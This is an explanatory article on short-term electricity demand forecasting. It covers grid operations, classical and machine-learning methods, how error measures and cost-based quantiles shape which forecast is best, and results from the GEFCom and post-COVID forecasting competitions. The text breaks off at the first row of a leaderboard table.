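# Machine learning and classical statistics in short-term electricity demand forecasting: the evidence, and how forecasts should be judged

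## How electricity demand is forecast and what the forecasts are used for

Short-term load forecasting predicts how much electricity a grid's customers will draw, from a few minutes to about two weeks ahead. This demand, which the industry calls load, is measured in megawatts (MW); a large nuclear reactor produces roughly 1,000 MW. Grid operators and the companies that sell power to homes and businesses use the forecasts to decide which power plants to start, how much spare capacity to hold and how much energy to buy. For a long time forecasters relied on statistical models whose form an analyst specified in advance. Since the 1990s they have also used neural networks, and later other kinds of machine learning, which learn more of that form from the data. Whether the newer methods forecast better, and whether better forecasts lead to better decisions, depends a good deal on how people use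 the forecasts.

### Why supply must match load, and what moves load

An alternating-current grid itself stores almost no energy. Its generators turn in step, at a speed that sets the frequency (60 cycles a second in North America, 50 in Europe). When customers draw more power than the plants supply, the difference comes from the energy of the spinning generators, which slow down, and the frequency falls. Automatic controls raise the output of other plants within seconds. If the shortfall is too big for them to correct, protective equipment cuts off customers to save the rest of the grid. Too much supply raises the frequency, which is also dangerous. Batteries ease the problem but don't remove it, because they too must deliver power at the moment it is used.

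Load is fairly predictable because it follows habit and weather. It falls at night, rises as people get up, and is lower at weekends. Load on a public holiday is usually closer to a Sunday's than to that of the weekday it falls on. Air conditioning raises load in hot weather and electric heating raises it in cold weather, so a graph of load against temperature is roughly U-shaped. Recent load also helps with forecasting, because whatever raised demand yesterday, such as extra shifts at a factory, often continues today. Load on the grid that ISO New England runs in six north-eastern US states averaged 13,441 MW in 2025, according to the operator's *2025 Annual Markets Report* (2026), but it dropped to 7,684 MW on a mild April day and passed 26,000 MW in a June heat wave. Rooftop solar explains much of the record low in April, as it supplied an estimated 4,586 MW in that hour. The operator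 does not meter this output, so it appears only as a reduction in load.

Which of these drivers matter depends on how far ahead the forecast reaches. Dumas and Cornélusse (2019), in *Classification of load forecasting studies by forecasting problem*, use a common division by horizon. Within a day, temperature changes little enough that past load alone is often sufficient for the forecast. From one day to two weeks, the forecaster needs a temperature forecast. Beyond two weeks, temperature forecasts are too unreliable to use, so short-term forecasting stops at about that point. They add that the one-day boundary can shift depending on how sensitive a grid is to temperature.

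### One forecast and the decisions that follow from it

New England's grid operator publishes its demand forecast for a Wednesday at about 9:30 on Tuesday morning. By 10:30, the companies that supply customers must bid for the energy they expect to need in each hour of Wednesday, and generators must submit their offers. An auction called the day-ahead market matches the bids and offers, and the operator publishes the resulting schedule by 13:30. These times come from the operator's training slides, *Unit Commitment and Dispatch* (Ma, 2024). Other grids run similar sequences at other hours.

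Suppliers buy nearly all their electricity in the day-ahead market. New England's day-ahead purchases came to 102% of actual load in 2025, which includes some buying by traders who serve no customers. In PJM, which runs the grid from New Jersey to Chicago, Monitoring Analytics' *2025 Annual State of the Market Report for PJM* (2026) puts day-ahead load at 800,515 gigawatt-hours against 810,894 in real time, a gap of about 1.3%. In these yearly totals, hours of over-buying cancel hours of under-buying, so the gap in any single hour is usually larger. A supplier that bought too little buys the rest at the real-time price, which it can't choose, and one that bought too much sells the surplus back at that price. On January 19, 2025, New England was warmer than forecast, suppliers had bought too much, and the real-time price averaged minus $66 per megawatt-hour between 9 and 10 in the morning.

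The same auction settles unit commitment, the decision about which plants to start and when. A plant that is running has a minimum output as well as a maximum, and starting it costs money before it has sold anything. Ma works through a case with three plants, all of them off at the start, and a single hour of load:

| Plant | Output range (MW) | Cost per MWh | Start-up and fixed running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
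| X | 50–100 | $10 | $2,000 |
| Y | 100–150 | $30 | $1,000 |
| Z | 75–300 | $40 | none |

The cheapest way to supply 100 MW is to run X alone, at $3,000. X is too small to supply 101 MW. X and Y together can't produce less than 150 MW, and X and Z can't produce less than 125 MW, so the cheapest option is Y alone, at $4,030. The extra megawatt raises the cost by a third and changes which plant runs. At 170 MW, the cheapest option is X and Z together, at $5,950. Real schedules have the same jumps, but with far more possibilities. For 32 plants over 24 hours, there are about 10^231 combinations of on and off, which the operator searches with optimisation software. The jumps are one reason the size of a forecast error is a poor guide to the harm it does. Some errors of several hundred megawatts don't change the schedule, while a small error near a threshold can lead the operator to run the wrong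 plant.

Whether the operator can correct the plan on Wednesday depends on how quickly power plants can start. About a quarter of US plants can go from cold to full output within an hour, according to *About 25% of U.S. power plants can start up within an hour* (2020), an article by the EIA, the US government's energy statistics agency. Most combined-cycle gas plants, an efficient type, need between one and twelve hours, and almost all nuclear plants need more than twelve. Ma explains that the day-ahead schedule instructs slow plants to run but is only a financial position for fast-start plants, which can reach minimum output within thirty minutes of an order and stop after an hour. The operator decides on the day whether to start a fast-start plant. A decision to start or stop a slow plant is also hard to reverse. One unit in Ma's full-day example must run for at least 16 hours once started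 and stay off for at least 64 once stopped.

Reserve is capacity that the operator holds ready in case load or supply departs from the plan. ISO New England's *ISO-NE's expanded day-ahead market goes live this month* (2025) compares it to an "insurance policy". New England keeps three main kinds: capacity on running plants that can deliver more within ten minutes, capacity on idle plants that can deliver within ten minutes, and capacity that can deliver within thirty. The requirement depends mostly on the largest single plant or power line that could fail. A demand forecast that is too low uses up some of this reserve, leaving less for a breakdown.

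Until March 2025, the load forecast from New England's grid operator was only advice to bidders in the day-ahead auction. The auction must now secure enough physical capability to cover that forecast, even where suppliers bid for less, and it buys reserves in the same calculation. *Day-Ahead Ancillary Services* (Withers, 2026) reports the market monitor's estimate that the new requirements together added $921 million in costs between March 2025 and January 2026, about 9% of the wholesale bill for energy and related services. Forecast errors therefore now affect prices directly, rather than through their influence on bids.

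By 17:00 on Tuesday the operator has also checked whether the auction's schedule provides enough capacity and reserve. According to ISO New England's *Perform Reserve Adequacy Analysis* (2024), staff take that schedule, replace the demand that suppliers bought with the operator's own forecast, and start more plants if capacity or reserve falls short, choosing those that cost least to start and run at minimum output. They repeat the check through Wednesday with newer forecasts. If load runs more than 400 MW above forecast and looks likely to stay there through the peak, they may start still more plants. With the forecast now included in the auction, the first check for each day added no plants in 2025.

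On Wednesday, dispatch software sets the output of each running plant every five minutes. It keeps each plant between its minimum and maximum and uses the cheapest first to meet the metered load. Dispatch can correct almost any forecast error that the running plants have room to cover, but it cannot use a slow-starting plant that nobody started on Tuesday. When the running plants have no room left, operators turn to fast-start plants. In New England, operators start the oil-fired ones by hand, partly to make up for load forecast errors. Those plants cost $285 per megawatt-hour to run in 2025.

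Batteries fit poorly into this sequence because their energy is limited. An owner charges when prices and load are expected to be low and discharges into the expected evening peak. Ma notes that the operator's software schedules energy-limited resources to reduce the cost of the whole day, so they may not run in its most expensive hours. If the forecast puts the peak at 5 pm and it comes at 7, the battery may be empty when the grid needs it. The owner can save only the charge that remains. For this use, the timing of the peak can matter more than its height, and an average of hourly errors barely measures timing.

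### The families of forecasting methods

For example, when Wednesday's 6 pm load is forecast at 9:30 am on Tuesday, the latest 6 pm load available is Monday's, from 48 hours before the target. The load in hour t is written y(t), and its forecast is written ŷ(t).

The simplest method, seasonal naive, repeats the same hour of the previous week:

ŷ(t) = y(t − 168)

In *Comparing peak electricity load forecasting models*, Wood, Matrone and colleagues (2026) forecast the daily peak of one American home and one Italian industrial building. Their simple rule was to repeat the peak from an earlier day, and they chose the interval by checking which past day most resembled the target. This was the day before for the home and the same day a week before for the industrial building. Grid operators don't rely on this rule, but it sets a minimum standard for other methods.

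Linear regression adds up separate effects. A typical version is

ŷ(t) = a + h(hour) + w(weekday or holiday) + b·T(t) + c·T(t)² + d·y(t − 48)

where T is the forecast temperature. The squared term lets load rise in both heat and cold. The analyst picks the terms, and the fitting procedure picks the numbers a, b, c, d and the hour and weekday effects that make the sum of squared errors on past data as small as possible.

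ARIMA and exponential smoothing work mainly from the load series itself. An ARIMA model first subtracts earlier values from the series to remove its trend or weekly pattern, for instance z(t) = y(t) − y(t − 168). It then predicts z from its own recent values and from the model's recent errors:

ẑ(t) = p·z(t − 1) + q·(error at t − 1)

The forecaster adds last week's load back at the end, and for hours further ahead puts earlier forecasts in place of loads not yet known. Exponential smoothing keeps a running estimate for, say, each hour of the week and updates it whenever a new observation comes in:

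new estimate = α·(latest load) + (1 − α)·(old estimate)

With α at 0.3, last week counts for 30% of the estimate, the week before for 21%, and so on down.

A generalized additive model has the layout of the regression but replaces its straight lines and squares with curves whose shape comes from the data:

ŷ(t) = a + f₁(temperature) + f₂(hour) + f₃(y(t − 48))

A penalty on wiggly curves stops each f from chasing noise. The analyst still decides which inputs enter and which of them may interact.

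Boosted trees remove that last restriction. A decision tree splits past hours into groups using yes-or-no conditions, such as whether the temperature is above 28 °C or the time is after 4 pm, and gives every hour in a group the same value. Boosting starts from the average load, fits a small tree to the remaining errors, adds a fraction of that tree's output to the forecast, and repeats this hundreds of times. The algorithm selects the conditions that reduce the error most, so the model can include combinations such as a hot weekday in the late afternoon without anyone specifying them.

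Neural networks chain many simple units. In the notation of Wood and colleagues each unit computes

output = σ(W·x + b)

a weighted sum of its inputs x plus a constant, passed through a bending function σ; training adjusts the weights W and constants b, usually in small steps that reduce the squared error. A recurrent network reads past hours in order and feeds each step's output into the next. The LSTM, the most common type in load forecasting, adds gates that control how much of the past it keeps. A transformer takes in the whole stretch of history at once and computes, for each hour it is forecasting, how much weight to put on every earlier part of it.

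Pretrained models are networks trained on large collections of other time series, then applied to a new grid with little or no fitting. Prognostica's *Foundation models in forecasting* explains that Amazon's Chronos first rescales the series and sorts its values into a fixed set of bins. This turns the load history into a string of symbols. The network predicts the next symbols much as a language model predicts words, and a last step converts them back into megawatts. Pretrained models are fast and give decent results where local data are scarce, but the user has little control over what they can do, and a model built specifically for that grid may still perform better.

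Classical and machine-learning methods overlap more than their names suggest. Regression on lagged load and boosted trees use much the same inputs: hour, weekday, temperature, and load two days and a week earlier. An analyst who gives the regression a separate temperature curve for each hour is specifying by hand an interaction that the trees would find in the data. A boosted model whose trees each contain a single split is an additive model, a sum of one curve per input. The methods differ in how much of the model's form the analyst fixes and how much comes from the data, and both approaches have drawbacks. Beyond the hottest day in the records, a tree model's forecast stops changing with temperature, while a regression extends its fitted curve, which may be right or wrong. Operators also combine the two kinds of method. ISO New England's forecasting procedure, for example, uses a neural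 network alongside a search for similar past days.

### Measuring the error

The error in an hour is actual load minus forecast load, so a positive error means the forecast was too low. The course slides *Forecasting in R* use this order. The textbook chapter *Error measures* subtracts the other way round, and anyone who reads that a forecast has "positive bias" should check which convention applies. Here is an invented evening:

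| Hour | Actual (MW) | Forecast (MW) | Error (MW) | Error as % of actual, sign dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 pm | 16,000 | 16,400 | −400 | 2.5 |
| 6 pm | 18,000 | 17,640 | +360 | 2.0 |
| 7 pm | 20,000 | 19,000 | +1,000 | 5.0 |
| 8 pm | 18,000 | 17,460 | +540 | 3.0 |
| 9 pm | 16,000 | 16,400 | −400 | 2.5 |

The mean error, which estimates bias, is the average of the signed errors, +1,100 / 5 = +220 MW, so the forecasts were too low on average. Mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of the errors, ignoring their signs, 2,700 / 5 = 540 MW. Root mean squared error (RMSE) is the square root of the average squared error, √(1,741,200 / 5) = √348,240 ≈ 590 MW. Mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) is the average of the last column, 15.0 / 5 = 3.0%.

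The 7 pm miss accounts for 37% of the sum of absolute errors used in the MAE and 57% of the sum of squared errors used in the RMSE, because squaring gives large errors extra weight. A 400 MW miss adds more to the MAPE when demand is 16,000 MW than when it is 20,000 MW, so the MAPE gives less weight to errors at the peak. The best forecast depends on which of these measures the forecaster wants to minimise. Five hours are too few to establish a bias, but if the same pattern recurred every evening, the forecast would be biased between 6 and 8 pm even if errors in the small hours brought its overall average error to zero.

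If every error had the opposite sign, the forecast for 7 pm would be 21,000 MW. MAE, RMSE and MAPE would stay the same, and only the mean error would change, to −220 MW. The operator would have to find another 1,000 MW at the peak under the first forecast, but would have unneeded plants running under the second.

These figures don't show whether an error of 540 MW is good, since some grids and seasons are harder to forecast than others. A skill score compares the error with that of a simple reference forecast. If repeating last week's loads would have given an MAE of 900 MW, the skill is 1 − 540/900 = 0.4. A score of zero would mean no improvement on the reference, and a negative score would mean the forecast was worse than the reference. Hyndman and Koehler's *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* (2006) argues for a related measure, which divides the MAE by a naive forecast's error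 on the data used for fitting.

A model's errors should be measured on hours it was not fitted to, because a flexible enough model can reproduce its past data almost perfectly, noise included, and still forecast the next week badly. Forecasters therefore fit models on earlier data and test them on later data, as they would have to in practice. Setting aside hours at random is not enough, because the load at 3 pm is close to the loads at 2 and 4 pm, and a model fitted to those two hours can easily estimate the one between them. Wood and colleagues fitted their models on the first 90% of each record, tested them on the last 10%, and tuned their regression-type model's settings on the earlier part only. This split is sound, but the test covers about five months of the home's four-year record and under four months of the industrial site's three-year record, so neither model was tested on a full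 year of seasons.

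## Why the best forecast depends on how errors are counted

A forecaster who knew the exact odds of every possible load tomorrow would still have to choose one number to publish, and the best choice depends on the measure of error. Suppose the load in some hour will be either 100 MW or 200 MW, with equal probability. Three possible forecasts then have these expected scores:

| Forecast (MW) | RMSE (MW) | MAE (MW) | MAPE (%) |
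|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 71 | 50 | 25 |
| 150 | 50 | 50 | 37.5 |
| 200 | 71 | 50 | 50 |

Suppose load will be either 100 MW or 200 MW, with equal probability. RMSE is lowest for a forecast of 150 MW, even though that load will not occur. MAE is the same for any forecast from 100 to 200 MW, because each extra megawatt moves the forecast one megawatt closer to one outcome and one megawatt further from the other. MAPE is lowest for a forecast of 100 MW, because it divides each error by the actual load. Forecasting 100 MW when load is 200 MW is a 50% error, but forecasting 200 MW when load is 100 MW is a 100% error.

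### What each measure rewards

Much the same reasoning applies when load can take any value in a range. Expected squared error is lowest when the forecast is the mean, and expected absolute error is lowest when it is the median, the value with half the probability on each side. Raising the forecast by a megawatt reduces the absolute error for loads above it and increases the error for loads below it, so moving towards the side with more probability lowers the expected error. MAPE works like absolute error, except that it divides each error by the actual load. In the example, this gives the two loads weights of 1/100 and 1/200, so the low load counts as if it had a probability of two thirds, and the median of the reweighted distribution is 100 MW.

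Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, calls this last value the median of order −1 and warns that MAPE tends to favour "severe underforecasts". He also ran a simulation to show how misleading a ranking can be. Three forecasters predicted a volatile asset value on 100,000 successive days. One, the "statistician", knew the process that generated the data and forecast its true mean each day. Another, the "pessimist", forecast 0.05 every day. The statistician had the lower squared error (5.07 against 7.61), but the pessimist had a slightly lower absolute error (0.96 against 0.97) and a percentage error about eighteen times smaller. A fourth forecaster, who also knew the process but could give a different forecast for each measure, did at least as well as the others on every measure.

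Kolassa made the same argument in *Why the “best” point forecast depends on the error or accuracy measure* (2020), a commentary on M4, a large competition among forecasting methods. In his section of *Forecasting* (2020), an encyclopedia of the field, he concludes that scoring one forecast on several measures usually makes no sense, because no single number can be best on all of them.

How much the choice between RMSE, MAE and MAPE matters for a grid depends on the shape of the uncertainty. The load of a whole region is far less lopsided than asset values that stay near zero and occasionally jump. Suppose tomorrow's 6 pm load follows a bell curve (a normal distribution) with a mean of 10,000 MW and a standard deviation of 300 MW. The mean and median are equal, so the same forecast minimizes both RMSE and MAE. The forecast with the lowest MAPE is only about 9 MW lower, which is roughly the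 variance divided by the mean. The choice matters much more for a single house, where load sits near zero until someone turns on an oven, and for a district with so much rooftop solar that its net load (load minus wind and solar output) passes through zero at midday.

This may explain why *On the selection of forecasting accuracy measures*, a large empirical comparison, found only small discrepancies between the rankings of forecasting methods under different common measures. If errors are small relative to load and fall evenly on both sides, the usual measures should mostly agree. But their agreement is weak evidence that the top-ranked forecast is the most useful, because none of them accounts for the difference in cost between a shortfall and a surplus.

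### Matching the score to the question

Gneiting proposes two ways out. The person who wants the forecast can announce the score in advance, and the forecaster can then choose the number that does best on it. Or that person can ask for a particular feature of the forecaster's uncertainty, such as the mean, and use a score that fits it. He calls a score S consistent for a feature t if reporting t always gives the lowest expected score:

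E[S(t, y)] ≤ E[S(x, y)] for every other forecast x

Squared error is consistent for the mean, which means that forecasters minimize their expected error by reporting the mean of their own probability distribution for load. The same is true of every score of the form φ(y) − φ(x) − φ′(x)(y − x), where x is the forecast, y is the load that occurs and φ is a convex (upward-curving) function. Squared error is the case φ(y) = y². Gneiting therefore accepts the common advice to use several measures, provided they are all consistent for the same feature of the distribution. Kolassa objects to mixing measures that reward different forecasts, which Gneiting's condition also rules out.

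Some features of the demand distribution have no consistent score. An operator might want a forecast of the average load in the highest 5% of outcomes, to judge how severe an evening peak could be. Gneiting proved that no score for that average alone can reliably reward honest forecasts.

The same mismatch can arise in training. Rostami-Tabar (2026), in *What Is the Best Point Forecast?*, notes that a model trained on squared error learns the mean and one trained on absolute error learns the median. Ordinary regression minimises squared error, while neural networks and boosted trees let the user choose the loss. When a study compares a least-squares regression with a network trained on absolute error and ranks them by MAE, part of the network's lead may come from forecasting the median instead of the mean. That part is probably small for a whole grid, but it could decide the ranking for a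 single house. Many networks are trained on the Huber loss, a compromise that squares small errors and counts large ones in proportion to their size. *Point forecasting and forecast evaluation with generalized Huber loss* (2021) derives the feature of the forecast distribution that minimises the expected Huber loss; the mean and the median are its limiting cases.

Grid operators often forecast each zone and add the results. Squared error has a clear advantage here because it favors the mean, and the mean load of two zones is the sum of their means. Medians add up only in special cases, such as symmetric uncertainty. *Do we want coherent hierarchical forecasts, or minimal MAPEs or MAEs?* (2022) gives an example with two unrelated quantities that have the same lopsided distribution, each with a mean of 2. The forecast with the lowest MAPE is 0.69 for each, which adds up to 1.39, but 2.67 for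 the total. An operator who picks zonal models by MAPE and adds their outputs will therefore get a system forecast that is too low, by an amount that grows with the uncertainty in each zone.

### Scaled errors

MAPE has a second weakness, which *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* sets out with three ordinary data series. Division by zero, or by something close to it, makes percentage errors infinite or enormous. Hyndman and Koehler's scaled measure, the mean absolute scaled error (MASE), avoids this. Its basic form is

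MASE = MAE / average of |y(t) − y(t − 1)| over the fitting data

The mean absolute scaled error (MASE) compares a forecast's errors with those of a naive rule that repeats the last value. A MASE of 2 means that the forecast's errors are on average twice as large as the rule's. The measure works even when actual values are near zero, and it allows comparisons between small and large utilities. Franses (2015), in *A note on the Mean Absolute Scaled Error*, argues that MASE also fits the standard test of whether one forecast's lead over another could be due to chance, while several rival measures do not.

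The MASE formula compares the forecast with a naive rule that uses the load one hour earlier, which nobody knows when forecasting Wednesday evening on Tuesday morning. A good day-ahead forecast can therefore easily have a MASE above 1. The documentation of mlr3forecast, a software package, gives a seasonal version that replaces y(t − 1) with y(t − m). Setting m to 168 gives the seasonal naive forecast, which the forecaster could have made. Under either rule, the denominator is a fixed number for each grid, so scaling doesn't change which forecast scores best on that grid, and MASE still rewards forecasting the median.

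### When a shortfall costs more than a surplus

So far a megawatt too many has counted the same as a megawatt too few, apart from the percentages. Now suppose that a supplier buys exactly its forecast, that each megawatt-hour it falls short costs it a, and that each surplus megawatt-hour costs it b. Consider raising the forecast by one megawatt. The supplier saves a if load turns out higher than the forecast and loses b if it doesn't. Raising the forecast pays until the two effects balance:

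a × P(load above forecast) = b × P(load at or below forecast)

The two probabilities add up to one, so the best forecast is the value that load stays at or below with probability

a / (a + b)

A value defined in this way is a quantile. When the costs are equal, the rule gives the one-half quantile, which is the median again. In inventory theory, the same result solves the newsvendor problem of how many papers to stock when unsold ones are worthless.

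Take the bell curve from before, with a mean of 10,000 MW and a standard deviation of 300 MW, and let a be $200 and b $20. The probability is 200/220, or about 91%, and a normal table puts that point 1.335 standard deviations above the mean, at about 10,400 MW. Over many such hours the two forecasts compare as follows:

| | Forecast 10,000 MW | Forecast 10,400 MW |
|---|---|---|
| Share of hours with a shortfall | 50% | 9% |
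| Average shortfall per hour (MWh) | 120 | 13 |
| Average surplus per hour (MWh) | 120 | 413 |
| MAE (MW) | 239 | 426 |
| RMSE (MW) | 300 | 500 |
| Expected cost per hour | $26,300 | $10,800 |

The higher forecast cuts the cost by 59% but raises MAE by 78%. Its mean error is −400 MW, which anyone checking for bias would flag as a fault. *Forecasting Electricity Prices* (Maciejowska, Uniejewski and Weron, 2022) cites an estimate that a utility with a 5,000 MW peak saves about $1.5 million a year for each 1% improvement in its day-ahead demand forecast. Conversions like this are safe only when the cost falls as the error measure improves, and in this example the cost falls while MAE gets worse.

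*Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (2015) states the same rule for someone buying protection. Each unit of protection costs C whether or not it is needed, and each unit that is needed but missing costs L, so the best quantile is 1 − C/L. With C at $20 and L at $220, this is again 91%. According to the paper, the rule fits companies choosing their bids in electricity markets and system operators deciding how much reserve to hold.

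Since the right quantile depends on a and b, one published number can't suit everyone. A company whose surpluses cost as much as its shortfalls should plan for 10,000 MW, and the supplier in the example for 10,400 MW, even if both hold the same view of Wednesday's load. If the forecaster adds 400 MW for the supplier without saying so, the other company buys too much, and a third user may add another margin on top. It is safer to publish the mean with several quantiles and let each user choose.

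Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, distinguished a weather forecast's consistency (how well it matches what the forecaster believes), quality (how well it matches what happens) and value (what its users gain). Adding a hidden margin reduces consistency in this sense, which concerns honesty and is broader than Gneiting's consistency, a property of scores. Murphy also noted that the relation between quality and value is nonlinear, and that value may even fall as quality rises unless analysts treat quality as having several aspects. The table above is an example of this if MAE is the only measure of quality.

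Quantiles, unlike means, don't add up across zones. Suppose two zones each have the distribution in the example and their errors are unrelated. If they plan separately, each holds a margin of about 400 MW, or 800 MW in all. The standard deviation of their combined load is 424 MW, so if they plan together, a margin of about 570 MW gives the same protection.

### Pinball loss

To rank forecasts of a quantile, the analyst needs a score that the true quantile minimises. The usual one is pinball loss. For a quantile with probability q, load y and forecast x, it is

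q × (y − x) if load is above the forecast
(1 − q) × (x − y) if load is at or below it

At q = 0.5, the pinball loss is half the absolute error. At q = 200/220, a megawatt-hour of shortfall counts ten times as much as a megawatt-hour of surplus, and multiplying the loss by 220 gives the supplier's cost in dollars. In the invented evening from the previous section, the forecast had an MAE of 540 MW, and reversing the sign of every error would leave the MAE unchanged. But at q = 200/220, the original forecast, which was too low at the peak, has an average pinball loss of 360 MW, while the reversed forecast has a loss of 180 MW.

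A simpler check, called calibration, is to count how often load stays below the forecast. For a 91% quantile forecast, this should happen in about 91% of hours. *Neural Multi-Quantile Forecasting for Optimal Inventory Management* (2021) uses calibration alongside pinball loss. Calibration alone isn't enough. Suppose someone found the load that last year's grid stayed below in 91% of hours and forecast that value for every hour. If the year repeated itself, the forecast would be well calibrated, but it would be thousands of megawatts too high for most of the night, which pinball loss would penalize.

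Averaging pinball loss over many evenly spaced quantiles closely approximates the continuous ranked probability score, a standard score for a whole forecast distribution. Quantile regression and many neural networks learn quantiles directly by training on pinball loss. Some researchers train the forecaster on the cost of the decisions based on its forecasts.

### A peak forecast at the wrong hour

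All these scores compare one hour at a time, so a forecast that gets the shape of the day right but the timing slightly wrong can score worse than one that misses the peak entirely. Suppose load is 16,000 MW all evening except for a one-hour peak of 20,000 MW at 6 pm. A forecast with a peak of the right height at 7 pm is 4,000 MW too low at 6 pm and 4,000 MW too high at 7 pm. Over the five hours from 4 pm to 8 pm, its MAE is 1,600 MW and its RMSE is 2,530 MW. A flat forecast of 16,000 MW is wrong only at 6 pm, so its MAE is 800 MW and its RMSE is 1,789 MW. Weather forecasters call this the double penalty, and they have the same problem when they forecast rainstorms in slightly the wrong place.

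The flat forecast scores better, but whether it is more useful depends on the decision. A slow plant that has to run for 16 hours once started will be on for the 6 pm peak even if the operator uses the late forecast and expects the peak at 7 pm. An operator using the flat forecast wouldn't start the plant. But a one-hour battery scheduled on the late forecast would miss the peak.

The double penalty also affects what models learn. Suppose load will peak at 20,000 MW at 5, 6 or 7 pm, with equal probability, and will be 16,000 MW in the other two hours. The median for each hour is 16,000 MW, so the forecast with the lowest expected MAE has no peak, even though the forecaster is certain there will be one. The forecast with the lowest expected RMSE is the mean, 17,333 MW in all three hours, which doesn't match load on any possible evening. A model trained to minimize either error will tend to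 flatten peaks whose timing it can't predict, and a lower average error may partly reflect this flattening.

### Limits of the quantile rule

The rule a/(a + b) assumes the costs are known. A supplier bidding on Tuesday morning doesn't know Wednesday's real-time price, and a shortfall is cheap if that price turns out low. If shortfalls cost $50 per megawatt-hour instead of $200, the best forecast in the example falls from 10,400 MW to about 10,170 MW; at $2,000 it rises to about 10,700 MW. Even a rough estimate of the cost brings much of the benefit. A supplier that planned for $50 when the true cost was $200 would pay about $15,200 an hour, compared with $10,800 with the right margin and $26,300 with none. A harder problem is that prices and errors are correlated. Load tends to exceed its forecast on unexpectedly hot days, when other suppliers are short too, so the average price over a year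 understates what a shortfall costs.

The uncertainty also varies. If the standard deviation on a hot day is 600 MW instead of 300 MW, the right margin doubles to about 800 MW, so a fixed allowance of 400 MW is too small.

The rule also requires costs to rise in proportion to the error. Power plant costs don't always do this. In Ma's three-plant example, going from 100 to 101 MW raised the cost by a third. If costs instead rose with the square of the error, and shortfalls still cost ten times as much as surpluses of the same size, the best forecast would be a statistic called an expectile, about 10,270 MW in the example, rather than the 91% quantile.

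Finally, the rule treats each hour as a separate decision. Suppose an operator plans for the 91% quantile in all 24 hours. If the errors move together perfectly, so that a warm day raises load throughout, the chance of at least one shortfall that day is 9%. If they are unrelated from hour to hour, it is 90%. The pinball loss is the same in both cases, because it averages hourly scores and each hour's distribution doesn't change. Real errors lie somewhere between, and how closely they move together matters for a battery, which may run empty if load stays above forecast for several hours in a row. Maciejowska and colleagues point out that power plant scheduling, storage and trading depend on the path of electricity prices over the whole day, which 24 separate distributions don't describe. The practical remedy is to simulate many days, often thousands, in which the hours vary together as they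 do in the historical record.

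## What public forecasting competitions have shown

Theory can show that the ranking of models depends on the score, but not which kind of model forecasts real load best. Donaldson, Browell and Gilbert (2023), in *Predicting the magnitude and timing of peak electricity demand*, found nearly 3,000 papers on short-term load forecasting, but the papers differ so much in data, error measures and comparison models that it is hard to tell which method is currently best.

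A public competition removes much of this confusion. The organisers give every team the same records, score all entries the same way, and hold back the loads to be forecast so that nobody can adjust a model to them. Each team also tunes its own method. In an ordinary paper, the same researchers tune the new method and its rivals, and they have more reason to work hard on the new one.

Most competitions cover one utility over a short period with one error measure, so another grid or another measure might produce a different winner. Leaderboards also rank teams rather than methods, and a skilled forecaster can do well with an ordinary method by choosing good inputs and noticing faults in the data.

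### The Global Energy Forecasting Competitions

Tao Hong of the University of North Carolina at Charlotte and his colleagues ran the best-known series, the Global Energy Forecasting Competitions (GEFCom) of 2012, 2014 and 2017. The series helped to establish a standard benchmark, a regression on the calendar and the temperature. In the form that Donaldson and colleagues use, it is

log ŷ(t) = a + d(weekday, hour) + m(month) + f(T, month) + g(T, hour)

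where f and g are cubic curves in the temperature T, with a separate curve for each month and each hour of the day. A later version adds the temperatures of the preceding hours, because buildings take time to warm up and cool down. Neither version uses past load.

In the Global Energy Forecasting Competition 2012, teams worked with hourly loads from 20 zones of a US utility. They had to forecast one week without knowing its temperatures and fill in earlier weeks that the organisers had removed from the record. Scoring used weighted squared errors, so large errors counted heavily. Ben Taieb and Hyndman (2014), who used boosting, finished fifth of 105 teams.

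The top three teams used quite different methods. Hong (2013), *GEFCom2012 Winners*, lists Colin Singleton and Nathaniel Charlton of Counting Lab, a British firm, in first place. They used a refined regression. James Lloyd of Cambridge University came second with boosting and Gaussian processes, which forecast from similar past cases. Lloyd (2014), *GEFCom2012 hierarchical load forecasting*, describes both as general-purpose algorithms that he barely adjusted for electricity, so machine learning can apparently replace some expert knowledge. The third team summed a smooth trend, a generalized additive model for temperature and the calendar, and a random forest (an average of many decision trees) that corrected the remaining errors.

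*GEFCom2012*, by that third team (Nedellec, Cugliari and Goude, 2014), also describes a flaw in the contest. Kaggle, the host website, published scores on part of the hidden data while the contest was running. The team tried several ways of forecasting the temperature and kept the one with the best public score. They later thought they had overfitted, matching that part of the data without improving the forecast in general. For the missing weeks, they also used data from the two weeks after each gap, which a real forecaster would not have.

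In 2014 the organisers asked for 99 quantiles of load, from 1% to 99%, for every hour of the following month. They ran twelve weekly rounds and scored the forecasts by pinball loss. The original plan for the final score did not account for scores varying more in some rounds than in others, so Hong (2014) replaced it with a rating relative to the benchmark. Additive models won, and a team called ADADA came second with a semi-parametric regression, which mixes fixed terms with flexible curves. *GEFCom2014 probabilistic electric load forecasting using time series and semi-parametric regression models* describes how that team produced many forecasts instead of one by simulating possible temperatures, running each through the regression, and adding the regression's past errors.

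The 2017 competition drew 177 teams, according to IEEE (2017), the engineering society that backed it. *Global energy forecasting competition 2017* (Hong, Xie and Black, 2019) reports that it was the first in the series to ask for forecasts in real time. The leading entries again used a mix of methods: quantile regression and additive models, boosted trees, and a combination of trees and neural networks. Smyl and Hua built that combination by taking a simple average of the quantiles from each model, and came third in the qualifying match (*Machine learning methods for GEFCom2017 probabilistic load forecasting*, 2019).

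No family of methods dominated the series. The organisers released the data in large blocks, so teams could rarely use recent load, and the results mostly reflect how well models captured the effects of weather and the calendar. Operators do have recent load, which is most valuable when people's habits have just changed.

### The post-COVID competition

The lockdowns of spring 2020 abruptly changed how people used electricity. In some countries use fell by more than 20%, and models that had learned from earlier years made large errors. In response, Farrokhabadi, Browell and colleagues ran a forecasting contest on IEEE DataPort, a data-sharing site, and describe the contest in *Day-Ahead Electricity Demand Forecasting Competition* (2022).

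The teams forecast the load of one undisclosed city, which averaged about 1,100 MW. They received hourly loads from March 2017 onwards, along with observed and forecast weather, and were not allowed to use outside data. On each of 30 consecutive days in March and April 2021, they got data up to 8 am and submitted 24 hourly forecasts for the following day, 16 to 40 hours ahead. The loads they were forecasting were two months old, from 18 January to 16 February, but the organisers had withheld them. The score was the mean absolute error over all 30 days, and 20 teams finished.

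The benchmark repeated the load of the latest complete day of the same type, where the types were weekday, Saturday and Sunday. The leaderboard on the competition's web page, Farrokhabadi, in *Day-Ahead Electricity Demand Forecasting*, gives these errors:

| Place | Method | MAE (kW) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Statistical and learned models, adapted daily and combined | 10,844 |
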